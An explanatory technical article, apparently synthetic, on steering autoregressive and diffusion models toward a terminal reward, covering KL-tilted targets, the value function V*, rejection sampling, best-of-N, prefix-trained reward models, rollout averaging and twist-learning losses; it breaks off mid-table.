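# Estimating rewards for partly generated samples: how the errors compound, and how importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo correct them

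## Generating in steps toward a reward given at the end

Generative models produce text, images or molecules through a long series of small random choices. People who use such a model usually want more than a typical output, such as a correct proof or a protein that binds to a given target. They can retrain the model toward that goal, or they can leave it unchanged and steer it while it generates. Steering is also called inference-time alignment or guided generation, among other names. The main difficulty is that the score that should guide each choice exists only for the finished output. Steering therefore requires predicting that score at each step, and the predictions are never quite right. Much of the research on steering is about how far these errors grow over hundreds of steps and what it takes to correct them.

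### Three kinds of step-by-step generation

Most language models today are autoregressive: they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. The model reads the prompt and everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token,

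p(a₁, …, a_H) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · … · p(a_H | a₁, …, a_{H−1}),

where the bar means "given". Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, describes this as splitting a hard task into a sequence of easier ones that all have the same form. The partial sample here is a prefix, the first h tokens of a text. Nothing in a prefix changes afterwards, so a wrong turn in the third line of a proof stays in the proof.

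Image generators, and many models of molecular structure, use continuous diffusion. Training takes real data x and mixes in Gaussian noise ε (independent random numbers from a bell curve) in growing amounts. At noise level t the mixture is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 at t = 0, which is clean data, to nearly 0 at t = T, which is almost pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the clean x from z_t. Many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, and the best prediction under squared error, x̂(z_t), is their average.

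Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, and each step draws a slightly cleaner state z_{t−1} from a normal distribution. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, give the usual form of that distribution. With α_t = ᾱ_t / ᾱ_{t−1}, its mean is

[ √α_t · (1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · z_t + √ᾱ_{t−1} · (1 − α_t) · x̂(z_t) ] / (1 − ᾱ_t),

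and its variance is (1 − α_t)(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) / (1 − ᾱ_t). At high noise the current state carries nearly all the weight in this sum; at the last step the prediction carries all of it and the variance is zero. The partial sample is a full-sized noisy image, and every pixel in it can still change.

Masked diffusion applies the same idea to text, with masks in place of noise. The forward process replaces each token, independently and with probability t, by a mask symbol, so at t = 1 every token is masked. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, LLaDA, from scratch. To generate, LLaDA starts from a fully masked response of a chosen length. In a step from level t down to level s, the network predicts all masked tokens at once. Each masked position then stays masked with probability s/t and otherwise receives its predicted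 token permanently. With 100 positions and four equal steps, each step fills about 25 positions, since the first (s/t = 3/4) fills about a quarter of the 100, the second (s/t = 2/3) about a third of the remaining 75, and so on. Nie and colleagues also tried keeping the predictions in which the network had most confidence instead of choosing at random, and *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends the model to image inputs, uses that variant.

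The partial sample here is a text with holes, which can be anywhere. According to *DSL-LLaDA* (2026), the scheme has two built-in sources of error. First, the sampler fills the positions of one step independently of each other, so a sentence that could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles" can end in "New Angeles". Second, no later step corrects a token once it is in place.

Some recent systems combine the approaches. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion language model scaled to 100 billion parameters. It writes blocks of tokens from left to right and runs masked diffusion inside each block; with blocks of a single token, it would be an ordinary autoregressive model. Google's DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces around 20 tokens per pass through the network, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026). But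 it scored below an autoregressive Gemma 4 of the same size on every quality test in Google's published comparison, which The Decoder describes in *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*.

For steering, a single description covers all of these. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, treat generation as a chain of H random steps,

x₀ → x₁ → … → x_H,

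in which each state depends only on the one before it. Here x₀ is the starting point, x_h is the partial sample after h steps, and x = x_H is the finished sample. For autoregressive text the state is the whole prefix, so looking only at the previous state loses nothing. For continuous diffusion the first step draws the initial noise, and h counts upward while the noise level t counts down. For masked diffusion H is the number of unmasking rounds, which the user picks. The pretrained generator, before any steering, is the base model, and p(x) is the probability (for images, the probability density) with which it ends at x. Golowich and colleagues had language models in mind; they expect the framework to cover diffusion too but did not test it there.

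### Reward, tilt and target

A terminal reward r(x) is a score for a finished sample. For a maths problem, it can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a protein, it can be a physics simulation's estimate of how tightly the molecule binds. Neither can be computed for a partial sample, because half a solution has no final answer to check and the simulation needs a whole molecule. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* describes the crucial difficulty as having to sample forward from the first state when the information about what is wanted is available only at the last.

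Going straight for the highest reward is risky. The reward is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure, and an output can score well and still be useless. The common remedy is to charge a price for straying from the base model, and the usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log( q(x) / p(x) ) ],

where E_q means the average over samples drawn from q. In words, it measures how much more probable q makes its own samples than p does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q produces things that p never would. The steering problem then becomes: find the distribution q that maximises

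E_q[ r(x) ] − β · KL(q ‖ p),

where the number β > 0 sets the price.

This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm turns the objective into

−β · E_q[ log( q(x) / ( p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) ) ].

The product p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z, and let π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The objective is then equal to

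β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when q = π, so π is the unique optimum. Any other q falls short of it by exactly β · KL(q ‖ π). Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* to treat the optimisation problem as a sampling problem, because a method that samples from π accurately also nearly maximises the objective.

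The factor exp(r(x)/β) is an example of a tilt, a nonnegative function φ(x) that reweights the base model p(x) to give the target distribution π(x) = p(x)φ(x)/Z. One extra point of reward multiplies a sample's weight by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. When β is very large, the target is nearly the same as the base model.

The other common tilt is 1 for samples that meet a requirement and 0 for the rest. The requirement may be that an answer is correct, that code parses, or that a text doesn't contain some forbidden word. The target is then the base model conditioned on success, so the relative probabilities of the successful samples are unchanged. Z is the base model's success rate.

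No practical sampler matches the target distribution exactly. Besides KL divergence, the usual measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart in total variation, and the KL divergence from the biased coin to the fair one is about 0.0201. For any two distributions, twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the KL divergence. For these coins it is 0.02, just under the KL divergence.

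Sampling from the target is a different task from finding the sample with the highest reward. Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 | Pure maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 76.8% | 0.04% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 9.9% | 23.0% | 97.3% | 0% |
| C | 1.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 100% |

The maximiser always picks C, which the base model finds very unlikely and whose small lead over B could well be a scoring error. The target favours B even at β = 0.1. Rohatgi and colleagues cite experimental evidence that sampling is the more robust way to use imperfect scores. They also construct a case in which algorithms built to maximise reward end up with less of it than algorithms built to sample, even with perfect guidance at every step. But someone who needs one correct proof doesn't need a set of proofs that matches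 the target distribution. For that person, accurate sampling is only a way to find a correct proof, and how well it works is an empirical question.

### Scoring only finished samples

The simplest methods leave generation unchanged. Rejection sampling draws a complete sample x from the base model and accepts it with probability φ(x)/M, where M is the largest value φ can take. If it rejects the sample, it starts again. The chance of drawing x and then accepting it is proportional to p(x)φ(x), so accepted samples follow the target distribution exactly. When the tilt φ is always 0 or 1, this means drawing samples until one succeeds.

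This can be slow, because each draw is accepted with probability Z/M, so an acceptance takes M/Z draws on average. Since π(x)/p(x) = φ(x)/Z, M/Z is also the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any finished sample. Rohatgi and colleagues call it the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

Best-of-N draws a number of complete samples, N, fixed in advance, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. It always returns a sample, but in general that sample does not follow the target distribution. With N = 1 the method samples from the base model, and as N grows it approaches pure reward maximisation. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, best-of-32 finds a solution about 3% of the time. Uehara and colleagues warn that the method can be highly inefficient when the reward is hard to optimise. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control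 with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also notes the risk of overoptimism. When scores contain errors, the highest of many scores is disproportionately likely to be too high.

The number of draws that rejection sampling needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a model chooses between two continuations at each of H steps, with probability 1/2 each, and only one of the two is right. The reward is 1 if all H choices are right and 0 otherwise. The target only doubles the probability of the right choice at each step, from 1/2 to 1, but a complete sample from the model succeeds with probability 1/2^H. Rejection sampling therefore needs 2^H draws per acceptance on average, which is about a thousand at H = 10, a million at H = 20 and a billion at H = 30.

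Sampling can take exponentially many draws even when the target leaves every step uncertain. If the target only raises the probability of a favoured choice from 1/4 to 1/2 at each of H steps, it raises the probability of a whole sequence by a factor of up to 2^H, and each acceptance takes 2^H draws on average. Even a factor of 1.1 per step grows to roughly 190 million over a text of 200 tokens.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no cleverer use of finished samples avoids this. That includes importance weights, which keep every draw and count some more than others. They hide a random set of winning samples, a fraction 10/C of all possible outputs, and choose β so that winning multiplies a sample's weight by C. The target then puts at least 90% of its probability on the winners. A method that makes fewer than C/40 reward calls has at most a one-in-four chance of finding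 even one winner, and without finding one it cannot distinguish this problem from a problem with no winners. Any method that only draws complete samples and scores them therefore needs on the order of C reward calls to get within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the target across all such problems.

This is a worst case, in which the successful samples are scattered at random, and many practical problems are easier. If a model solves a problem one time in five, it needs five draws on average to find a solution, and there is little reason to use a more elaborate method. The exponential growth in computation matters when success depends on many choices that the base model makes badly.

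It also disappears if the sampler gets feedback before the end. In the example with 20 binary choices, if a checker could tell after each step whether the latest choice was right, the sampler would redraw each wrong choice immediately. It would average two draws per step and finish after about 40 single-step draws, instead of a million complete samples.

The checker's output was simple in that case because each choice was plainly right or wrong. Real partial samples are rarely that clear. A half-written proof can be correct so far but not lead to a complete proof, or it can contain a mistake that most continuations would fix. A half-denoised image could still become many different pictures. What number should each partial sample get so that a sampler guided by these numbers at every step samples from exactly the target distribution?

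## The value of a partial sample and the exact step-by-step sampler

That number is the average tilt of the finished samples that the base model would go on to produce. For a partial sample x_h, after h of H steps, the true value is

V*(x_h) = E_p[ φ(x_H) | x_h ],

where the average runs over everything the base model might do from x_h onwards, with no steering. If the tilt is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V* is simply the chance that the base model finishes correctly from here. For a finished sample there is nothing left to average, so V*(x_H) = φ(x_H). At the starting point the average covers every possible sample, so V*(x₀) is the target's constant Z.

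### Steering with the true value

Let the base model take one more step from x_h. Averaging over all continuations of x_h gives the same result as averaging over the continuations of each possible next state and then over the next states themselves:

V*(x_h) = Σ p(x_{h+1} | x_h) · V*(x_{h+1}).

The sum runs over all possible next states (for noisy images it is an integral). A draft with value 0.3 can move to a value of 0.1 or 0.5, but under the base model the next value is 0.3 on average.

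The exact sampler moves from x_h to x_{h+1} with probability

p(x_{h+1} | x_h) · V*(x_{h+1}) / V*(x_h).

These probabilities sum to 1 because of the recursion above. To see where the sampler ends up, multiply its H steps:

p(x₁ | x₀) · V*(x₁)/V*(x₀) × p(x₂ | x₁) · V*(x₂)/V*(x₁) × … × p(x_H | x_{H−1}) · V*(x_H)/V*(x_{H−1}).

Every value between the first and the last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. This leaves the base model's probability of the whole path times V*(x_H)/V*(x₀) = φ(x_H)/Z. For autoregressive text, a path and a finished text are the same thing, so this is already the target probability. In diffusion, many paths end at the same x, and adding up their probabilities gives p(x)φ(x)/Z, which is again the target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove the step formula for text, Golowich and colleagues state it for any chain of random steps, and Uehara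 and colleagues give the corresponding theorem for diffusion.

Multiplying the exact sampler's step probabilities up to step h gives p(x_h) · V*(x_h)/Z, the probability that it passes through x_h. So V*(x_h)/Z is the factor by which the target raises or lowers the base model's probability of a partial sample. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from this property. They look for the reweighting of the base model's prefixes that reproduces the target's distribution over prefixes, and they find that it is V*, up to a constant factor for each length. The constant doesn't affect the sampler, because the sampler scales its next-step probabilities to sum to 1.

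In diffusion the formula also applies to the initial noise, so the exact sampler favours starting noise that tends to lead to high tilts. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* points out that ignoring this can bias the result. If the denoising steps add so much fresh randomness that the finished sample no longer depends on the starting noise, then V* equals Z for every starting noise and this bias disappears.

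### A two-token example

Suppose a text has two tokens. The base model starts with A or B, with probability 1/2 each. After A its second token makes the text correct with probability 0.1, and after B with probability 0.5. The tilt is 1 for correct texts and 0 for the rest, so

V*(A) = 0.1, V*(B) = 0.5, V*(start) = ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.3.

The exact sampler picks B with probability ½ · 0.5/0.3 = 5/6 and A with probability ½ · 0.1/0.3 = 1/6. At the second step, a correct token has value 1 and a wrong one has value 0. The sampler therefore writes a correct token with probability 0.1 · 1/0.1 = 1 after A and 0.5 · 1/0.5 = 1 after B, so every text it produces is correct.

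The target can also be checked by counting. Out of 100 texts from the base model, about 50 start with A, of which 5 are correct, and about 50 start with B, of which 25 are correct. Of the 30 correct texts, 25 start with B, which is 5/6. A sampler that always took the token with the higher value would also write only correct texts, but none of them would start with A, although 1/6 of the base model's correct texts do.

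Sampling still takes computation when V* is known. With a small vocabulary, the sampler can compute the value after every possible next token and draw from the reweighted list. With a large one, Rohatgi and colleagues use rejection at each step. They draw a next token from the base model and accept it with probability V*(next) / (C · V*(now)), where C is the step coverage, the largest factor by which the target raises the base model's probability of any single step. This takes C draws per step on average, so C · H for a whole text. In the earlier example of a favoured choice raised from 1/4 to 1/2, C is 2, so about 2H single-step draws replace the 2^H complete samples.

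Rohatgi and colleagues also say that step coverage is never larger than the corresponding factor for whole texts. This is false in the two-token example, where the target raises the probability of a correct token after A from 0.1 to 1, a factor of 10, but raises the probability of any complete text by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Step-by-step sampling still takes fewer single-token draws here, provided the sampler uses a separate bound for each prefix, because it rarely chooses A. It needs 5/3 draws for the first token, then 2 after B or 10 after A, for an average total of 5. Rejecting complete texts takes about 6.7. The difference is small with two tokens but grows quickly with length.

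### The soft value

It may seem odd that V* averages over unsteered continuations when the sampler will go on steering. For the tilt exp(r/β), a change of scale explains why this works. Define the soft value as

v(x_h) = β · log V*(x_h) = β · log E_p[ exp(r(x_H)/β) | x_h ].

The value v(x_h) has the same units as the reward. The maximum of the steering objective in the previous section is β · log Z. The same algebra, applied only to the remaining steps, shows that v(x_h), which is an average over unsteered continuations, is also the highest value that any steering from x_h can reach for the expected reward minus the KL penalty for those steps.

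The soft value has a recursion of its own, which Rohatgi and colleagues write in two equivalent ways. In one, v(x_h) is the maximum, over all ways of choosing the next step, of the expected next soft value minus β times the KL divergence of that choice from the base model's. In the other,

v(x_h) = β · log E_p[ exp(v(x_{h+1})/β) | x_h ],

which is the recursion for V* with a logarithm taken. The exact sampler in this notation multiplies the base model's probability of each next step by exp((v(next) − v(now))/β).

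The parameter β sets how much the soft value v favours rare high rewards. As β grows, the penalty for straying from the base model outweighs any gain in reward, and v approaches the mean reward of unsteered continuations. As β shrinks to zero, the penalty vanishes and v approaches the highest reward the base model can reach.

### Three substitutes for V*

V* generally differs from three other natural scores for a partial sample: the mean future reward, the best reachable reward, and a judgment of whether the steps so far are correct. The table compares the mean and best rewards with the soft value and V* for three partial samples at β = 0.1.

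| What the base model earns from here | Mean reward | Best reachable reward | Soft value | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 148 |
| 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.931 | 11,014 |
| 1 once in a thousand tries, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.314 | 23 |

The safe sample and the even gamble have the same mean, but their values are e⁵ and (1 + e¹⁰)/2, which differ by a factor of about 74. If the base model is equally likely to move to either, the exact sampler takes the gamble 98.7% of the time. A sampler that used the mean in place of the soft value would choose each half the time. The gamble's soft value is about 0.93 because steering can turn the 50% chance of a reward of 1 into near-certainty, with a penalty of β · log 2, or about 0.07. At β = 1 the two values differ by a factor of only 1.13, so using the mean would be nearly good enough.

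Mean reward is the right score for choosing one of several drafts when the unmodified base model will then finish the chosen draft once, because it equals the expected reward of the result. Mean reward also equals V* whenever the tilt is the reward itself, as it is when the target keeps only correct answers. In this setting, Golowich and colleagues treat a process reward model, a trained model that scores partial solutions, as an estimate of V*. With the exponential tilt, mean reward and V* differ even for rewards of 0 and 1. If s is the chance of success, then V* = 1 + s · (exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 1, doubling s from 0.25 to 0.5 raises V* only from 1.43 to 1.86, so a sampler that used s in place of V* would favor promising partial samples too strongly.

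The best reachable reward errs in the other direction, because it ignores how hard the good outcome is to reach. It gives the long shot in the last row the same value as the even gamble and a much higher value than the safe sample. Under V*, the safe sample is worth over six times as much as the long shot, because the penalty for forcing a one-in-a-thousand event, about 0.69, cancels most of the reward.

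But for someone who wants a single sample with the highest possible reward and doesn't mind how improbable it is, the best reachable reward is the right score for a prefix. Beam search, for example, extends each of its W prefixes by every possible token, keeps the W highest-scoring results, and repeats. Rohatgi and colleagues note that if the score is the best reachable reward, beam search finds an optimal text even with W = 1.

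They then show what happens if beam search ranks prefixes by V* instead. The base model writes 20 random bits. A string that starts with 1 has reward 1/512. A string that starts with 0 has reward 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and reward 0 otherwise. The tilt is the reward. In the first half of the string, every prefix that starts with 0 has V* = 1/1024 and every prefix that starts with 1 has V* = 1/512. Any beam of up to 512 prefixes ends up with only prefixes that start with 1, so the search returns a string with reward 1/512. The exact sampler uses the same values but starts with 0 a third of the time, and those strings always have reward 1, so its average reward is above 1/3. Taking logarithms doesn't help, since it doesn't change the ranking of prefixes. In a similar example with an exponential tilt, sampling gets an average reward of about 2/3 and beam search gets 1/2. On other problems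 beam search does better than sampling, as Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge.

V* depends only on what comes next, not on whether the steps so far are correct. Suppose one half-written proof has no errors but takes an approach that the base model completes once in a hundred tries. Another contains a slip, but the model usually notices and repairs it, and reaches a correct proof 60% of the time. For a target that keeps correct proofs, V* is 60 times as high for the flawed draft as for the clean one. A teacher who wants to mark the first mistake in a student's work needs to know whether each step is correct, so V* would be useless for that.

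The same confusion arises in practice when enforcing rules about forbidden words. A common method samples from the base model and blocks only the tokens that would break the rule immediately, so each prefix scores 1 if it is clean so far and 0 if not. Rohatgi and colleagues used this method to get a one-sentence story without the letter "e" from a small language model. In one result, someone buys "two hamburgars". The text up to "hamburg" contains no "e", so the check passes it. But the base model would almost always continue with an "e", so V* at that point is probably close to zero, and the exact sampler would rarely have started the word.

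### One quantity, several names

Several fields arrived at V* separately and use different names for it. In sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that carry many partial samples forward together, V* is called the optimal twist. "Twist" refers to bending the distribution over partial samples toward the target, and V* is "optimal" because it minimises the variance of the weights these methods use to correct their samples. Zhao and colleagues use the term for language models, and *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* uses it for masked diffusion.

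Reinforcement learning works with the logarithm of V*. The soft value function of Uehara and colleagues is β · log V*, though they write α for β, and their soft Bellman equation is the recursion above. The word "soft" distinguishes it from ordinary dynamic programming, which takes the maximum over next states at each step. The soft recursion becomes that maximum as β goes to zero.

In probability theory, the exact sampler is known as a Doob h-transform with h = V*. An h-transform multiplies the probability of each move in a random process by h(next)/h(now), where h is a chosen function. A classic use is to condition a process on where it will end. For a diffusion that runs in continuous time, with a steady drift plus random noise of strength σ, *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* shows that the equivalent change is to add σ² · ∇log V* to the drift. This pushes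 the state in the direction in which log V* rises fastest.

According to the same source, the transform is consistent for any function that satisfies the recursion, not only V*. Such a function is the true value for the tilt defined by the numbers it assigns to finished samples. To be V* for a given task, it must also match φ on those samples.

The least technical name is "look-ahead function", which Uehara and colleagues use for the soft value. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) describes V* itself as a look-ahead evaluator. When the tilt is the probability that a classifier assigns to a label y, V* is the probability of y given the partial sample, which papers on guiding image models often write as p(y | x_t).

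Notation and terminology vary across these fields and are easy to misread. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* uses V for the logarithm of what Golowich and colleagues call V*. In reinforcement learning, "optimal value function" without the word "soft" usually means the best reachable reward, so Rohatgi and colleagues add a subscript to their V* to prevent that reading.

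### Why V* is rarely computable

Computing the value from its definition requires averaging over all continuations. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations when 20 tokens are left to write. The recursion doesn't avoid this calculation, because it replaces one unknown value with 50,000 unknown values one token later, and each of those with 50,000 more.

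Recursions of this kind are fast only when many partial samples share the same future. Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy model where this holds. The model generates each letter by choosing a, b or c with equal probability, and the target forbids c. Any prefix without a c has the value (2/3)ⁿ when n letters remain. A real language model conditions each token on the whole prefix, so different prefixes generally have different futures and cannot be merged.

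Computing V* can be hard even without large networks. Let the base model flip H fair coins, let each coin set one variable of a logical formula to true or false, and let the tilt be 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. Generating and scoring a sample are both easy. V* after h flips, multiplied by 2^(H−h), is the number of ways to set the remaining variables so that the formula is true. Even deciding whether that number is above zero is the satisfiability problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case.

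The exponential lower bound for methods that score only finished samples also implies that there is no generally fast way to get the exact sampler's values from the base model and the terminal reward. With a small vocabulary, the sampler needs only a modest number of these values per step, so a fast way to get them would let it beat the bound. Zhu and Lu prove a similar result.

One can still estimate V* at a single partial sample by letting the base model finish it many times and averaging the tilts. This estimate is unbiased, but its error depends on how rare the good outcomes are. If one continuation in a thousand succeeds, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100,000 continuations. With only 100, all the continuations of the long shot in the table fail about 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1 instead of 23. The sampler would also have to repeat this for every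 candidate at every step.

For diffusion, the average is over all the noise that later steps might add, and each continuation takes many passes through the network. Besides the missing value function, Uehara and colleagues list choosing the next state as the second practical obstacle, because there are too many possible next images to evaluate them all. For masked diffusion, *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* counts K^L possible next sequences for a vocabulary of K tokens and a text of length L.

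Practical systems therefore replace V* with a value estimate V̂, which people either design by hand or learn from data (*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026).

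## Scoring unfinished text

For text, the easiest value estimate to obtain is the score from a reward model already trained on complete answers. Such a model can also be run on unfinished answers, and some steering methods rely on this. At each step, they score the prefix extended by a candidate token, multiply the score by a constant, and add the result to that token's log-probability. Whether the score of an unfinished answer is meaningful depends on what the reward model learned in training.

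### Reward models trained on complete answers

Most such models learn from pairs of complete answers in which a person preferred one. The usual loss, named after Bradley and Terry, is

−log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under this model, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

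*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which minimises this loss can give prefixes any scores. The proof writes the score of a text as a sum of contributions, one per token, so a prefix's score is the sum so far. The preference data determine only the total for each complete answer. If a three-token answer scores 3, the contributions could be 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or 10, −10 and 3, and the loss would be the same. With 0, 0 and 3, every unfinished prefix scores 0, so a sampler steered by these scores behaves exactly like the base model until the last token.

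The theorem is about what the loss determines, but a real network uses the same weights for prefixes and complete answers. It therefore can't score each prefix independently, and some of what it learned about complete answers probably carries over. To see how much, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left the last ten whole. Two people then judged which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs but only 43% to 50% of the cut ones, about what guessing would give. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten pairs at each length.

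### Labels inherited from the full text

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train on prefixes as well. For each length i, the loss becomes

−log σ( r(first i tokens of the winner) − r(first i tokens of the loser) ).

Each prefix gets the label of the full text, so nobody has to compare unfinished answers. The method also doesn't need any new text from the base model. Training for a summarisation task took about two hours on four GPUs.

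With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, σ of the difference between two prefix scores equals the probability that, in the preference data, an answer beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second. This isn't V*, because the continuations come from whatever people or models wrote the dataset and may look nothing like the base model's. A narrow win also counts as much as a large one, whereas V* averages the tilt.

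The equality can fail even with unlimited data, because giving each prefix a single score can't represent a cycle. For example, continuations of prefix A may usually beat those of B, while B's usually beat C's and C's usually beat A's, as happens with nontransitive dice.

The inherited scores don't satisfy the recursion for V* either, so the factors no longer cancel along a text. Rashid and colleagues prove that the resulting sampler mixes a different target distribution for each prefix length. They accept this to keep the method fast.

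In their experiments, prefix training raised the average reward of GPT-2 Large's summaries from 1.57 to 2.06 when both methods always took the highest-scoring token, and to 2.36 with sampling. On a dialogue task, the improvement over the complete-answer model was not statistically significant. Drawing ten complete answers and keeping the best did much better on that task, with an average reward of 0.17 against −0.88.

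Fitting every prefix to the final label is an older idea. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained a small model on two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Their loss is the squared difference between each prefix's score and the whole comment's rating, weighted by the prefix's length in tokens, so the last prefix of a 20-token comment counts 20 times as much as the first. The score estimates the average rating of comments that start with that prefix, where the continuations again come from human writers, not the base model.

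Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, later found a fault in inherited labels. Suppose that the best possible answer shares its opening with two poor ones, and the dataset compares each of the three with a middling answer that opens differently. The middling answer loses to the best one and beats both poor ones, so the shared opening wins one comparison in three, and training scores it below the middling answer's opening. An opening's score thus depends on how often the dataset happens to include poor continuations of it.

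Rashid and colleagues raise a similar objection to controlled decoding, a method that trains a prefix scorer on the base model's own continuations. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, and another always leads to 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so the scorer ranks the second opening higher, although only the first can reach 6. They conclude that a prefix score should not depend on the base model.

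That conclusion follows if the aim is the highest reachable reward, but not if the aim is to sample from the target distribution, which itself depends on the base model. For the tilt exp(r/β) with β = 1, the risky opening also has the higher V*, at about 202 compared with 55 for the safe one. The order reverses when β is above about 3. As in the previous section, mean reward is a poor substitute for V* when β is small.

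Their own method trains the score of each prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, while a Bradley–Terry loss fixes the scores of complete answers. If both conditions hold exactly, each prefix's score is the highest reward reachable from it. The network scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so finding the maximum takes little compute. On summaries by a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for inherited labels and 1.15 for controlled decoding. Generation took 5 minutes, compared with about 30 for the other two. These results are good if the goal is high reward, but they don't measure how closely the samples follow the target.

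*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses next-token probabilities to link the scores of neighbouring prefixes. If the reward is read as a chance of success, the recursion for V* implies that writing a token with probability P can change the value by at most 1 − P, so a token with probability 0.99 can change it by at most 0.01. The paper adds a loss term that gives each prefix the label of the full answer, with a weight that grows with the next token's probability and with how strongly the neighbouring prefix's score supports the label. With 40,000 training examples, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%. RewardBench is a set of comparisons between complete answers, so the gain is only weak evidence that the prefix scores are more accurate.

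### Averaging rollouts

Estimating V* itself requires continuations from the base model. A rollout is a continuation that is run to the end and scored. Averaging the tilts of many rollouts needs no training, but the estimate is unreliable when success is rare (see the previous section).

Suppose the base model completes a certain prefix correctly once in a hundred tries. The probability that 100 rollouts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the estimate is then zero. A sampler that picks steps in proportion to V̂ will never take the step that leads to this prefix, so it can't produce any of the correct texts that begin with it. When at least one rollout succeeds, the estimate averages 0.0158, which is 58% above the true value of 0.01. About 300 rollouts reduce the risk of a zero estimate to 5%.

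Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the count avoids estimates of zero. A hundred failures then give an estimate of 1/102, which is close to the truth in this case. But prefixes that can never succeed get the same estimate, so the sampler wastes computation on them.

Running rollouts at every token also takes a lot of compute. For a text of 500 tokens with 20 candidates per token and 100 rollouts per candidate, the base model must write a million continuations of about 250 tokens on average. Those 250 million tokens would be enough for 500,000 complete texts. If the base model succeeds more often than once in 500,000 tries, drawing complete texts until one is correct takes fewer tokens on average. Scoring only at the end of each reasoning step, with 20 steps of 25 tokens, reduces the total to just under 10 million tokens, which still equals about 19,000 complete texts.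 It therefore makes more sense to run rollouts once, to train a network that predicts their outcome.

### Training a network to predict V*

The training methods differ in which error they control. The global error at a prefix is the ratio V̂(x_h)/V*(x_h). The local error, also called the Bellman error, is the ratio of V̂(x_h) to the average of V̂ one step later under the base model. Both ratios equal 1 everywhere if the estimate is perfect. If V̂ equals the tilt on finished texts and the local error is 1 at every prefix, then V̂ = V* by the recursion.

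In the table, π_h is the target's distribution over prefixes of length h, and π̂_h is the distribution proportional to p(x_h)V̂(x_h). Zhao and colleagues give all five losses, shown here in a single notation.

| Method | Loss, averaged over training examples | Best possible V̂ | Error controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error regression (controlled decoding) | (φ(x_H) − V̂(x_h))² | V* | global |
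| Classification of rollouts (FUDGE) | −φ(x_H) log V̂(x_h) − (1 − φ(x_H)) log(1 − V̂(x_h)) | V* | global |
| Contrastive twist learning | KL(π_h ‖ π̂_h) | V* times a constant for each length | global |
| Density-ratio classification (SIXO) | −log[V̂/(1 + V̂)] on prefixes from π_h; −log[1/(1 + V̂)] on prefixes from p | V*/Z | global |
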